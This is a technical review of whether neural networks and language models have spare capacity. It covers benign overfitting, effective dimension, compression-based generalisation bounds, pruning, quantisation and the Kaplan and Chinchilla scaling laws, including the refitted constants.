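The norm of the weights cannot be the whole explanation, even for linear models. Zhang and colleagues fitted a standard set of handwritten digits exactly by solving a system of linear equations, and misclassified only 1.2% of new digits. When they first passed the images through a filter that picks out edges, the error fell to 0.6%, although the norm of the minimum-norm solution rose from 220 to 390. Preferring small weights helps to choose among solutions built on the same features, but it is not a reliable way to judge which features are good.

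### When fitting noise is harmless

Extra weights are harmless only if they can absorb the noise without absorbing the signal. In the formula's setting, the minimum-norm solution spreads both over all the features, so it reduces the noise but also loses much of the signal. With 100 examples and 1,000 equally important features, the fit misses nine-tenths of the squared signal on average.

Suppose the scale now gives 100 readings that average 3, and each has a sticker with one of a million serial numbers, all different in this sample. The model has one weight shared by every reading and another for each serial number. To fit the readings exactly with the smallest weights, it sets the shared weight to 300/101, or 2.97, and uses the serial numbers' weights to make up the differences, so it memorises all the noise. But a new reading will almost certainly have a new serial number, whose weight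 is zero, so the prediction is 2.97. The chance that it repeats an old serial number, and therefore an old error, is 1 in 10,000. If there were only 100 serial numbers, every new prediction would repeat an old error.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out in general when this is possible. (Peter Bartlett had also proved the earlier theorem about the size of weights.) Sort the directions in which the inputs vary by their variance, v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ v₃ and so on, and set the first k aside as important. Two quantities describe the tail that remains:

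rₖ = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …) / vₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …)² / (vₖ₊₁² + vₖ₊₂² + …)

If all the directions in the tail have equal variance, both are simply the number of directions in it. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a certain constant times n. When k* is small compared with n, the error due to fitted noise is, up to constant factors,

σ²(k*/n + n/R), with R calculated for the tail after k*.

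Harmless fitting therefore requires few important directions compared with the number of examples, and a tail with many more directions than examples. To preserve the signal, the total variance must also be small compared with n times the largest single variance. The sticker example has one important direction and a million in the tail, so the formula gives 1/100 + 100/1,000,000, or about 0.01σ². (The theorem assumes inputs more random than the stickers, but the arithmetic comes out the same.)

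In this setting, harmless interpolation requires more parameters than examples. The extra directions absorb noise but hardly affect predictions on new inputs, so those predictions are still good. Bartlett and colleagues did not extend the result to deep networks. Very wide networks behave almost like linear models in a space with a suitable tail, but they break the theorem's independence assumption. In an intermediate outcome, called "tempered" overfitting, fitted noise does lasting but limited damage. *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) cites a tempered-overfitting result for neural networks in which the number of examples needed does not depend on the number of weights.

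### Counting directions instead of weights

With n examples and more than n weights, a linear model always has directions in which the weights can move without changing any fitted value. Maddox and colleagues use this to replace the raw number of weights with an effective dimension. It comes from the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If the curvatures along the separate directions are h₁, h₂ and so on, the effective dimension is

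h₁/(h₁ + z) + h₂/(h₂ + z) + …

where z is a positive constant that sets how flat a direction must be to count as undetermined. With z = 1 and curvatures of 99, 9 and 0, the effective dimension is 0.99 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.89. Steep directions count as nearly one each and flat ones as nearly zero, so n examples can determine at most n directions in a linear model, however many weights it has.

In one test, a network with 2,181 weights learned to separate 1,000 points arranged in a spiral. Moving the weights by half their total length in the 500 flattest directions left the classification of every point unchanged. A move one-hundredth as large in the three steepest directions clearly shifted the boundary between the classes. Among ResNet18s of different widths that reached almost no training loss on CIFAR-100, effective dimension rose and fell with test loss, even though it was calculated from training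 data alone. The wider networks had more weights but a lower effective dimension.

The match with test loss is an empirical observation, and the theorem covers only predictions on the training data. In the scale example, moving the three-weight solution along one direction gives weights of 4, −20 and 0. Both fitted readings stay the same, but the new prediction changes from 4.1 to −16. So moving along a direction that the training data leave undetermined can greatly change predictions on new inputs, though it hardly did in the networks tested. Rescaling weights in neighbouring layers can also change the curvature, and so the measure, without changing any output. The measure suits comparisons between networks of the same design that have all fitted their training data.

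A model can have a low effective dimension even when all its weights affect its predictions. In the model y = (u + v)x, the data determine only the sum of u and v. One of the two directions in weight space is free, because raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. But deleting either weight would change the predictions, unless that weight was already zero.

Curvature can also be misleading. If the true slope is zero, the loss of the model y = uvx is proportional to (uv)². At u = v = 0 the curvature is zero in every direction, so the effective dimension computed from it is zero, yet the loss rises if both weights move. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models like this, uses volume instead of curvature. The share of weight settings with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ as ε approaches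 zero, where λ is called the learning coefficient. In an ordinary model with k well-determined parameters, λ is k/2. For y = uvx it is ½, the same as for a model with one parameter.

In classical statistics, minimum description length assigns ½ log₂ n bits to each of a model's k parameters, where n is the number of data points. In Watanabe's theory, the total is about λ log₂ n bits, where λ is the learning coefficient and can be far below k/2. This formula holds for large amounts of data and for a Bayesian average over weight settings, whereas ordinary training produces a single setting. For deep networks, researchers usually have to estimate λ by random sampling around the trained weights.

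### Guarantees for networks that compress well

Effective dimension and the learning coefficient describe simplicity but don't by themselves bound the error of a particular trained network. Description length does. Choose a code for networks before looking at the data, and let C be the number of bits that the trained network takes up in it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √( [C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / 2n )

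Like VC theory, the bound covers every network in the code at once, but it gives a tighter guarantee for networks with shorter descriptions, and it doesn't use the raw number of weights. It can therefore separate the two cases that the VC bound could not. A network that reproduces 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels must typically take about 166,000 bits to describe, which puts the bound on the gap above 100%, so it rightly guarantees nothing. If a network that fits the true labels compresses to 10,000 bits, the gap is at most about 26 percentage points.

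It is hard to find a short enough description of a trained network. AlexNet takes up 1.9 billion bits at 32 bits per weight. With its 1.2 million training images, the bound guarantees a generalisation gap under 10 percentage points only if the network compresses to about 35,000 bits. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues (2022) obtained useful bounds for image classifiers by restricting training to a small number of directions in weight space and storing the result at low precision. Wilson, a co-author of that work, notes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that such bounds can follow double descent, because past the peak in test error, larger networks reach a similar training loss but can be more compressible.

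Lotfi and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), obtaining bounds that guarantee better performance than random guessing for models of nearly a billion weights. Larger models again compressed better. However, the guarantees apply to the compressed models, which wrote poor text. A follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), treated individual tokens instead of whole documents as data points and extended the bounds to models that people use, including one with 70 billion weights.

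At that scale, the amount of data can be enough to give a guarantee, even if the model has no more weights than it needs. If Llama 3 8B's training tokens were independent draws, the formula would limit the gap for a yes-or-no question about the next token to about 5 percentage points, even with all 128 billion bits of its weights uncompressed.

### Objections to double descent

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), argue that in several classical models the second descent comes from plotting two kinds of complexity on a single axis. The clearest case is an experiment by Belkin and colleagues with decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions. They first grew a single tree until it fitted the training data exactly, then kept the trees at full size and averaged more and more of them. The number of parameters rose throughout, but growing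 a tree makes its predictions more erratic, while averaging trees makes the predictions steadier.

Curth and colleagues find a similar switch in linear regression. Until the number of features reaches n, the number of training examples, each new feature lets the model fit the data in another direction. After that, no directions remain, and new features only change which exact fit has the smallest weights. When they plotted error against the effective number of parameters that a model uses on new inputs, the double-descent curves became the traditional U. Their analysis covers trees, boosting and linear models. The argument doesn't carry over directly to the ResNet experiments, where only one setting, the width, increased throughout, but the effective dimensions that Maddox and colleagues measured suggest a similar conclusion.

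Wilson argues that none of this needs a new theory. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* traces double descent back three decades, reproduces it in both a linear model and a ResNet18, and argues that bounds based on compressibility already account for it. The random-label experiments don't contradict this view, since they undermine only bounds that ignore which function the network has learned. This kind of theory can certify that a trained network is simple after someone has compressed it, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent found a compressible solution.

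### Language models

Double descent generally does not appear in studies that train language models at many sizes. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that ordinary practices such as early stopping may remove it. A simpler reason not to expect it is that the second descent begins once a model can fit all its training data, and a model like Llama 3 8B is far too small to do that.

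Language models do reach that region when data are scarce. Nakkiran and colleagues found a peak in test loss in translation transformers without added noise, and Morris and colleagues found that double descent begins around the point where the data, measured in bits, exceed a model's capacity. Toy models of how networks represent features show a related pattern. Larger size can also be harmful when data are scarce. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that larger models begin to overfit sooner when trained on a small body of text for hundreds of passes.

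In a review in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) conclude from two decades of work that "dimensionality itself is rarely the fundamental obstacle". Success depends on whether the problem has a simple structure that the method can exploit. But the sharpest results still assume linear models and independent, normally distributed inputs, which are very different from text. The evidence here shows that excess parameters can be harmless in networks that have them. It doesn't establish that a language model can fit its training text exactly, including the noise, without making its predictions worse. It also leaves open whether a model that cannot fit its training data has any excess parameters.

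Parameters do outnumber training examples in fine-tuning, where a developer adapts a finished language model to a task with a much smaller dataset. The popular method LoRA freezes the original weights and learns only a low-rank update, the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an update of rank 8 has about 66,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Maleki and colleagues report that such updates perform about as well as retraining every weight. Adapting the model therefore takes few adjustable numbers, but the adapted model still uses all its frozen weights, so the success of a small update is not evidence that those weights contribute nothing.

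## What survives when a trained network is compressed

Compression is the most direct test of waste. If a finished network works as well after a developer deletes half its weights, it no longer needed those weights. Researchers have run this test since 1990, and have removed nine-tenths of the weights from some image networks without making them perform worse. They can remove a much smaller share from language models, and the size of that share depends on what they measure afterwards.

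### Deleting weights

Pruning means removing parts of a network after training, and the obvious place to start is with the smallest weights. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), pointed out that a small weight can still matter, and estimated each weight's importance from the shape of the loss around it. If each weight uᵢ changes by a small amount δuᵢ, the loss E changes by

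δE = Σ gᵢδuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδuᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδuᵢδuⱼ + smaller terms

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss along weight i, hᵢᵢ is its curvature, and hᵢⱼ describes how two different weights interact. Three approximations make this manageable. At the end of training the loss is near a minimum, so the slopes are close to zero. The method also ignores the interactions, which run into the millions even for a network of 2,600 weights, and the smaller terms. Deleting weight k changes it by −uₖ, so the estimated damage, called its saliency, is

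sₖ = ½ hₖₖuₖ²

A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.01 has a saliency of 0.02. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 10 has a saliency of 0.05, so deleting it is worse, even though it is twenty times smaller.

Le Cun and colleagues tried this on a network that read handwritten digits, with 2,578 weights and about 9,300 training examples. The estimate matched the real damage for roughly the first 800 deletions, after which the terms it neglected began to matter. With retraining, about 1,500 weights (60%) could be deleted before the error changed much on either training or test digits. The network was compressible even though it had nearly four training examples for every weight, and so was not over-parameterised by that measure.

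They also cut a whole layer out of an earlier network, which removed half of its 10,000 weights. The squared error rose tenfold on the training digits and by 50% on the test digits, yet the network misclassified slightly fewer test digits. Whether the layer was wasteful depends on which of these measures the user cares about.

Pruning methods that ignore interactions between weights can miss redundancy. In the model y = (u + v)x, deleting either weight does no damage if the other is adjusted to keep the sum the same. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) accounted for these interactions by using all the second derivatives, and reported that the simpler methods "often remove the wrong weights".

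Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, went back to deleting the smallest weights but alternated deletion with retraining. They reduced AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million while its error rate stayed at 42.8%, and VGG-16, a larger image network, from 138 million to 10.3 million. Without retraining, AlexNet could lose only about half its connections before accuracy suffered. Retraining lets the remaining weights compensate for the deleted ones, so removing about 90% of the weights this way doesn't mean that those weights had been doing nothing.

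About 97% of the deleted weights came from AlexNet's three fully connected layers, in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before. The two largest of these kept 9% of their weights, while the five convolutional layers kept 37% overall. Much of the waste was therefore specific to this design, and other designers had already started replacing such layers with simple averaging. The pruned AlexNet still had more than five weights for every training image, so it remained over-parameterised in the sense of having more weights than training examples.

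### Describing many weights with few numbers

*Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning* (Denil, Shakibi and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to predict most of a network's weights from a few of them. In an image network, the first-layer weights of one unit form a small picture, and neighbouring pixels in it usually have similar values. The method writes a layer's weight matrix as a product, W = UV, fixes U in advance to express this expected smoothness, and trains only V. In the best case, it predicted more than 95% of a network's weights with no loss of accuracy. These weights were redundant, but the network still used them. The saving also depended on a good choice of U, and training both factors without that prior knowledge hurt performance.

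Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, took the idea further by choosing the pattern at random. They fixed a network's D starting weights, θ₀, and a random matrix P with D rows and d columns. Training could adjust only the d numbers in z:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" (Li et al., 2018) restricts training to d random directions in weight space, so every weight can change, but not independently. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that gives 90% of the performance of ordinary training. In the paper's toy example, 1,000 weights form ten groups of 100, and the loss is zero when each group has the right sum. Ten random directions are enough to set the ten sums, and the weights can vary in the remaining 990 dimensions without changing the loss.

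A digit-reading network with 199,210 weights had an intrinsic dimension of about 750, or 0.4% of its number of weights. Across 20 such networks of different widths and depths, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Extra weights mostly added directions in which the solution could vary freely, as one would expect if the task determines how many dimensions are needed.

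But the 90% threshold is lenient. On handwritten digits, it allows an error rate of about 10%, several times what ordinary training achieves. Li and colleagues found that fully matching a well-tuned network's performance could take nearly as many directions as the network had weights. Harder tasks needed more directions even at the 90% threshold. A compact network with 1.25 million weights needed over 500,000 directions on ImageNet, and memorising random labels for 50,000 digits took 190,000.

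*Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) took its directions from the path of an ordinary training run, which cut the number needed by about a factor of ten and gave nearly full accuracy. However, finding those directions requires training the whole network first, and they contain much of what it learned.

The same objection applies more strongly to fine-tuning. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used the weights of a trained language model as θ₀. Adjusting 207 numbers was enough for RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, to reach 90% of full performance at recognising paraphrases. Those numbers take up less than a kilobyte, but like a LoRA update they work only with the frozen weights.

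Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that the count fell steadily as pre-training went on, and that larger models tended to need fewer numbers than smaller ones. The count is better read as a measure of how much a model still has to learn for the task. A well-trained model already represents most of what the paraphrase test requires, so a small adjustment is enough. If the count instead measured how many weights the model needed, a model would need fewer weights the more it had learned.

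### Training the small network from the start

If a tenth of the weights is enough, a developer could save effort by training only that tenth. In practice, pruned designs had usually done worse when researchers trained them from fresh random weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that the starting values made the difference. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give a network random weights and keep a copy of them.
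2. Train the network.
3. Delete some of its smallest weights, for example 20%.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in the copy, and repeat from step 2.

A small network found this way is a "winning ticket" if it can be trained alone to match the original network's accuracy in at most as many training steps. The hypothesis is that large, randomly initialised networks generally contain a winning ticket.

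In a digit-reading network with 266,000 weights, tickets with 21% of the weights learned fastest, reaching their lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Tickets with only 3.6% of the weights, or about 9,600, matched the full network's accuracy. When Frankle and Carbin gave the surviving weights new random starting values, accuracy fell below the full network's once only 21% of the original weights remained.

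The result was less clear in deeper networks. In two of them, the procedure failed at the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Raising the rate gradually from zero fixed this for one, while the other also needed a lower rate. Frankle and Carbin also confirmed a finding by Liu and colleagues that one deep network could lose up to 80% of its weights and then train well from new random values. Starting values mattered only when more weights than that were removed. All the experiments used small image datasets, because finding a ticket takes 15 or more training runs.

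A winning ticket proves that a small network can learn the task from the right initial weights, but these experiments found winning tickets only by training the large network first. Just recording which 9,600 of the 266,000 weights to keep takes about 60,000 bits, and that choice came from the training data. A network that is easy to shrink after training may therefore have been impossible, in practice, to train at the smaller size.

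Distillation is another way to get a small network from a large one. A small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained "teacher", which makes the student easier to train. A language-model student can learn from the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, whereas ordinary text shows only the token that came next. If the student succeeds, a network of its size can represent what it learned, but it might not have learned the same thing from the text alone.

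Weights can also help during training even if they are later pruned. *The Journey Matters* (2025) pruned language models during pre-training, removing 20% to 80% of the prunable weights. The usual scaling law, which predicts loss from model size and data, fitted both pruned and unpruned models when size was measured as the average number of weights over pre-training. The final number alone would have left out the contribution of the pruned weights.

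In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) directly compare pruned language models with models of the same size trained from scratch. They trained a network with the Llama 3.1 8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, pruned half of it, and retrained the rest on another 50 billion. They also trained networks of the pruned size from random weights, either on the same 50 billion tokens or on all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests.

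| What they removed | Pruned and retrained | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Units within the layers | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Individual weights | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

With equal total data, the networks trained at the smaller size caught up with the pruned ones, except that networks pruned by deleting individual weights stayed about one percentage point ahead. Training at half size was therefore not much of a handicap. However, the large network was lightly trained, with 25 tokens per weight compared with nearly 1,900 for Llama 3 8B.

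### Pruned language models

Pruning at the scale of modern language models became practical in 2023 with SparseGPT, by Frantar and Alistarh. According to Xu and colleagues, SparseGPT removes weights layer by layer so that each layer's outputs change as little as possible, an idea from Hassibi and Stork. Wanda, a method that needs less computation, scores each weight by its magnitude multiplied by the typical size of its input. Both are usually tested with half the weights removed and no lengthy retraining. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov and colleagues removed entire layers and found that some models could lose up to about half of them before question-answering scores collapsed.

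Harder tests don't support the conclusion, suggested by these figures, that half of a language model is spare. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) removed about 43% of the weights of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. With the best method, in which an AI agent guided the pruning, accuracy fell from 77% to 57% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and from 51% to 25% on factual questions from FreebaseQA. A standard method that deletes two weights in every group of four reduced accuracy to 31% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and to almost zero on FreebaseQA.

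The loss on ordinary text also rose. Even with the agent's guidance, perplexity (the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain) went from 9.7 to 19.1, an increase in loss of almost one bit per token.

Multiple-choice tests can miss this kind of damage. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, deleted half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda and tested it on the same questions with multiple-choice and written answers. Accuracy on written answers fell by 1 percentage point in English but by 21 in Swahili. Among questions the intact model had got right in both formats, the pruned model could still pick the answer from a list but no longer wrote it for 39% in Swahili and 12% in English.

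The pruned model still ranked most of those answers highly, with the first token of the right answer typically third or fourth among its candidates. When the experimenters sampled ten answers to each question, the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell only from 57.0% before pruning to 56.3% after. The deleted weights had therefore contributed something, often just enough to put the right answer first. Smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to recognise the right answer too.

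Tasks with many steps also leave less room for error. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with just two layers removed kept between 88% and 95% of its score on school mathematics problems, and between 71% and 79% on one set of programming problems, depending on the method used to choose the layers. Zhang and Lange (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, tested models that control household devices. Ordinary models tolerated only a narrow range of pruning before performance dropped sharply. Models got the details of a command wrong, such as which device to use, before they got its general intent wrong. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, tolerated considerably more pruning.

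A benchmark score can rise even as compression makes a model worse. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) narrowed the layers of a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights until its MMLU accuracy fell from 56% to 26%, about the level of guessing, while one score on a truthfulness test rose from 39% to 46%. The scoring rule probably caused the rise, because a stricter score on the same test stayed almost flat in a smaller model.

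Some of what pruning removes may be unwanted, such as memorised training text. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in the text, when they appeared redundant on a chosen benchmark. The benchmark score held or improved, but the models reproduced fewer passages of their training text word for word, so the removed heads had contributed to recitation.

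Retraining can recover a surprising amount of performance even after extreme pruning. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) deleted 99% of the weights of Llama 2 7B and, with a purpose-built retraining method, reached a perplexity of 19.7 on a standard set of Wikipedia text, compared with between 5 and 6 for the intact model. The pruned network can evidently still write rough English, but its predictions are worse by nearly 2 bits per token, which is a very large loss for a system meant to predict text.

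### Storing each weight in fewer bits

Quantisation keeps every weight but rounds it. A common method splits the weights into groups of about 128, gives each group its own scale, and rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. With four bits per weight there are 16 allowed values, and an 8-billion-weight model shrinks from 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to a little over 4. Better methods choose the rounding to minimise the change in each layer's outputs rather than in its weights.

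A model that still works after its weights are rounded has spare digits, which are different from spare weights. Changing a weight from 0.734 to 0.7 may do no harm even where changing it to zero would badly damage the model. This is consistent with the estimate by Morris and colleagues that networks store 3.5 to 4 bits per weight, since a model could use every weight and still have little need for most of the 16 bits in each.

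Digits and weights can substitute for each other to some extent. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models whose weights had low precision throughout training, and found that the loss behaved as if the models had fewer weights. Their formula for the effective number is

N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/γ))

where N is the actual number of weights, P is the number of bits in each, and γ is a constant fitted to the results. If γ were 2.5, for example, 8-bit weights would be worth 96% of full-precision ones and 4-bit weights 80%. The first bits contribute most, and those beyond about eight add very little. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fitted a law of the same general kind to larger models, with 0.8 to 3.9 billion weights.

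### Do longer-trained models compress worse?

If training gradually fills a network, a model with more training tokens per weight should suffer more when someone rounds its weights. Kumar and colleagues tested this with models of 30 to 220 million weights, trained at 16-bit precision on up to 26 billion tokens and rounded afterwards. The increase in loss followed

δ = C · (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) · e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of training tokens and a, b, c and C are fitted constants. The exponents a and b came out similar, so the damage depended roughly on tokens per weight. For small models trained on a great deal of text, additional training eventually made the rounded model worse, although the unrounded one kept improving. Kumar and colleagues suggested that longer training packs more information into the weights, which makes any disturbance more harmful.

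*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found the same trend in larger models. It used more than 1,500 rounded versions of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. The models had 160 million to 12 billion weights and up to 206 billion training tokens, and the fitted law was

δ = 0.017 · D^0.525 / (N^0.226 · P^5.50)

Doubling the training text raises the damage from rounding by 44%, and rounding to 3 bits instead of 4 makes it almost five times as large. The paper proposes using this damage to judge how fully trained a model is. It estimates that a 7-billion-weight model would need to train on 4.5 trillion tokens before 4-bit rounding cut the probability of the right token by about a fifth. This estimate is a long extrapolation, because 4.5 trillion tokens is more than twenty times the longest training run in the fitted data.

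The two laws also differ in what they predict when a model and its training text both grow tenfold. Tokens per weight stay the same, so the law of Kumar and colleagues predicts about the same damage, while the Pythia law predicts that the damage doubles. Only the Kumar law fits the simple explanation that each weight fills up as its share of the text grows.

Other changes to the weights besides rounding can also hurt long-trained models more. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that changes of equal size caused more forgetting in models with longer pre-training. In some cases, extra pre-training made the final fine-tuned model worse.

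The main objection is that these comparisons may have varied more than the amount of training text. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training so that the weights settle. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) tracked the damage from rounding weights throughout the training of several open models. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the damage rose early in training, then stayed nearly flat for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant. It rose sharply only when the learning rate began to fall.

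They then trained their own models with 160 million weights on 12 to 100 billion tokens of text, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run. Rounding to 4 bits did similar damage to all of them. They reproduced the earlier trend when they used the same kind of learning-rate schedule as Kumar and colleagues. When they instead held the rate constant and then lowered it over a short final period, the trend disappeared at 160 million weights but only weakened at 70 million, so training length may still have some effect in very small models.

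*Optimal Brain Damage* helps explain this. If rounding moves weight i by εᵢ, then by the same approximation the damage is about ½ Σ hᵢᵢεᵢ², so it grows with the curvature of the loss. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured the curvature and found that it rose sharply as the learning rate fell. They also compared models with the same design and training text but different peak learning rates. Even when two of these models had similar losses before rounding, rounding did less damage to the one trained at the higher rate. Rounding damage is therefore a poor measure of how much of a model's capacity is in use, since it can differ between models that have learned about equally well from the same text.

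The test's premise is also doubtful. Like Llama 3 8B, the models with 160 million weights had been trained on far more text than they could store long before they were rounded, since even the shortest run used 75 tokens per weight. After that, further training can change what the weights store, but there is no empty space left to fill. These studies also rounded or shifted weights without deleting any, so their results are better evidence about spare digits than about spare weights.

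## How prediction error falls as language models grow

In scaling experiments, researchers train models of many sizes and record how far the loss falls as the models grow, rather than removing capacity from a finished model as in compression experiments. The results are the main support for the view that language models are short of capacity.

1. Predicting text is so hard that no trained model exhausts what there is to learn.
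2. Adding parameters keeps lowering the loss.
3. So training presses every model to use the capacity it has.

Researchers have measured the second step over a wide but finite range of model sizes. The first step is an inference, because nobody has an independent measure of how predictable text is. The third is also an inference, because it concerns what happens inside a single model, and comparing the losses of different models gives only indirect evidence about that.

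### Loss and size

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers. When all the models learned from the same 23 billion tokens until their loss had nearly stopped falling, the test loss followed a power law in the number of weights, N:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

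Each doubling of the number of parameters, N, multiplied the loss by 2^−0.076, a reduction of about 5%. The data stayed the same, so this is direct evidence that the models were limited by their capacity. The arrangement of the weights mattered much less than their number. At a fixed N, the ratio of a model's width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss.

The trend showed no sign of levelling off. Kaplan and colleagues noted that it must eventually do so, because text is partly unpredictable and the loss therefore cannot fall to zero, as the formula implies it would. They also found that their laws for data and computation contradicted each other at around a trillion weights and a trillion tokens. They conjectured that a transformer of that size might have extracted all the reliable information in text, though they thought the numbers could be off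 by a factor of ten either way.

### Separating size from data

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* allowed for unpredictable text by adding a constant, and gave size and data a term each:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which still could not predict the random part of text. A/N^α is the extra loss that a transformer with only N weights would have even if it were perfectly trained. B/D^β is the extra loss from training with a limited number of updates on a limited sample of D tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to more than 400 training runs, with models of 70 million to 16 billion weights and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The losses are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

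For a model with the size and training data of Llama 3 8B, N^α is (8 × 10⁹)^0.34, or about 2,330, so the size term is 406.4/2,330 = 0.17. D^β is (15 × 10¹²)^0.28, or about 4,890, so the data term is 0.08. The table compares this model with two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Its last two columns use corrected constants from a later study.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Size term, refitted | Data term, refitted |
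|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Gopher's excess loss comes mostly from too little data, and Llama 3 8B's comes mostly from too few weights. Under the formula, every model is capacity-limited to some degree, because A/N^α is above zero for any finite N. Hoffmann and colleagues chose to fit a curve with this property, so a good fit cannot show that the returns from size continue forever.

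Hoffmann and colleagues tested the theory by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 collections they tried, and scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam against Gopher's 60.0%.

For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger and training it on 1.8 times as many tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. The disagreement came largely from the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their runs, so measurements taken partway through came before the learning rate had fallen and the weights had settled. This made short runs look worse than they needed to and exaggerated the benefit of a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues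 matched the schedule to the length of each run. In a direct comparison with equal compute, their model with 2.8 billion weights outperformed the one with 4.7 billion that the earlier law recommended.

### The corrected constants

The formula also gives the best size for a fixed budget. A developer can add 1% more weights and use 1% fewer tokens at about the same cost. This lowers the size term by α% and raises the data term by β%. At the best size the two effects cancel, so

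α × size term = β × data term

For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 on the left and 0.046 on the right, so the model was too big by its designers' own formula. The published fit implies about 70 tokens per weight. Chinchilla had 20, which Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods supported.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found the problem. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published graph, fitted the same formula, and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original lead authors later confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added to the error, because a small change in an exponent has a large effect when D is in the billions. With the new constants, both sides are 0.028 for Chinchilla, and the best ratio is again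 about 20 tokens per weight.

The correction hardly changes the size terms, but it makes Llama 3 8B look even more limited by its number of weights. With the published constants, doubling its weights would lower the loss by 0.037 nats and doubling its training text would lower it by 0.015. With the refitted constants, the gain from doubling the weights is still 0.037 nats, but the gain from doubling the text falls to 0.007. The published constants also imply that an 8-billion-weight model would match the loss of the larger Chinchilla after about 26 trillion tokens, whereas the refitted ones imply that it would fall slightly short even with unlimited text.

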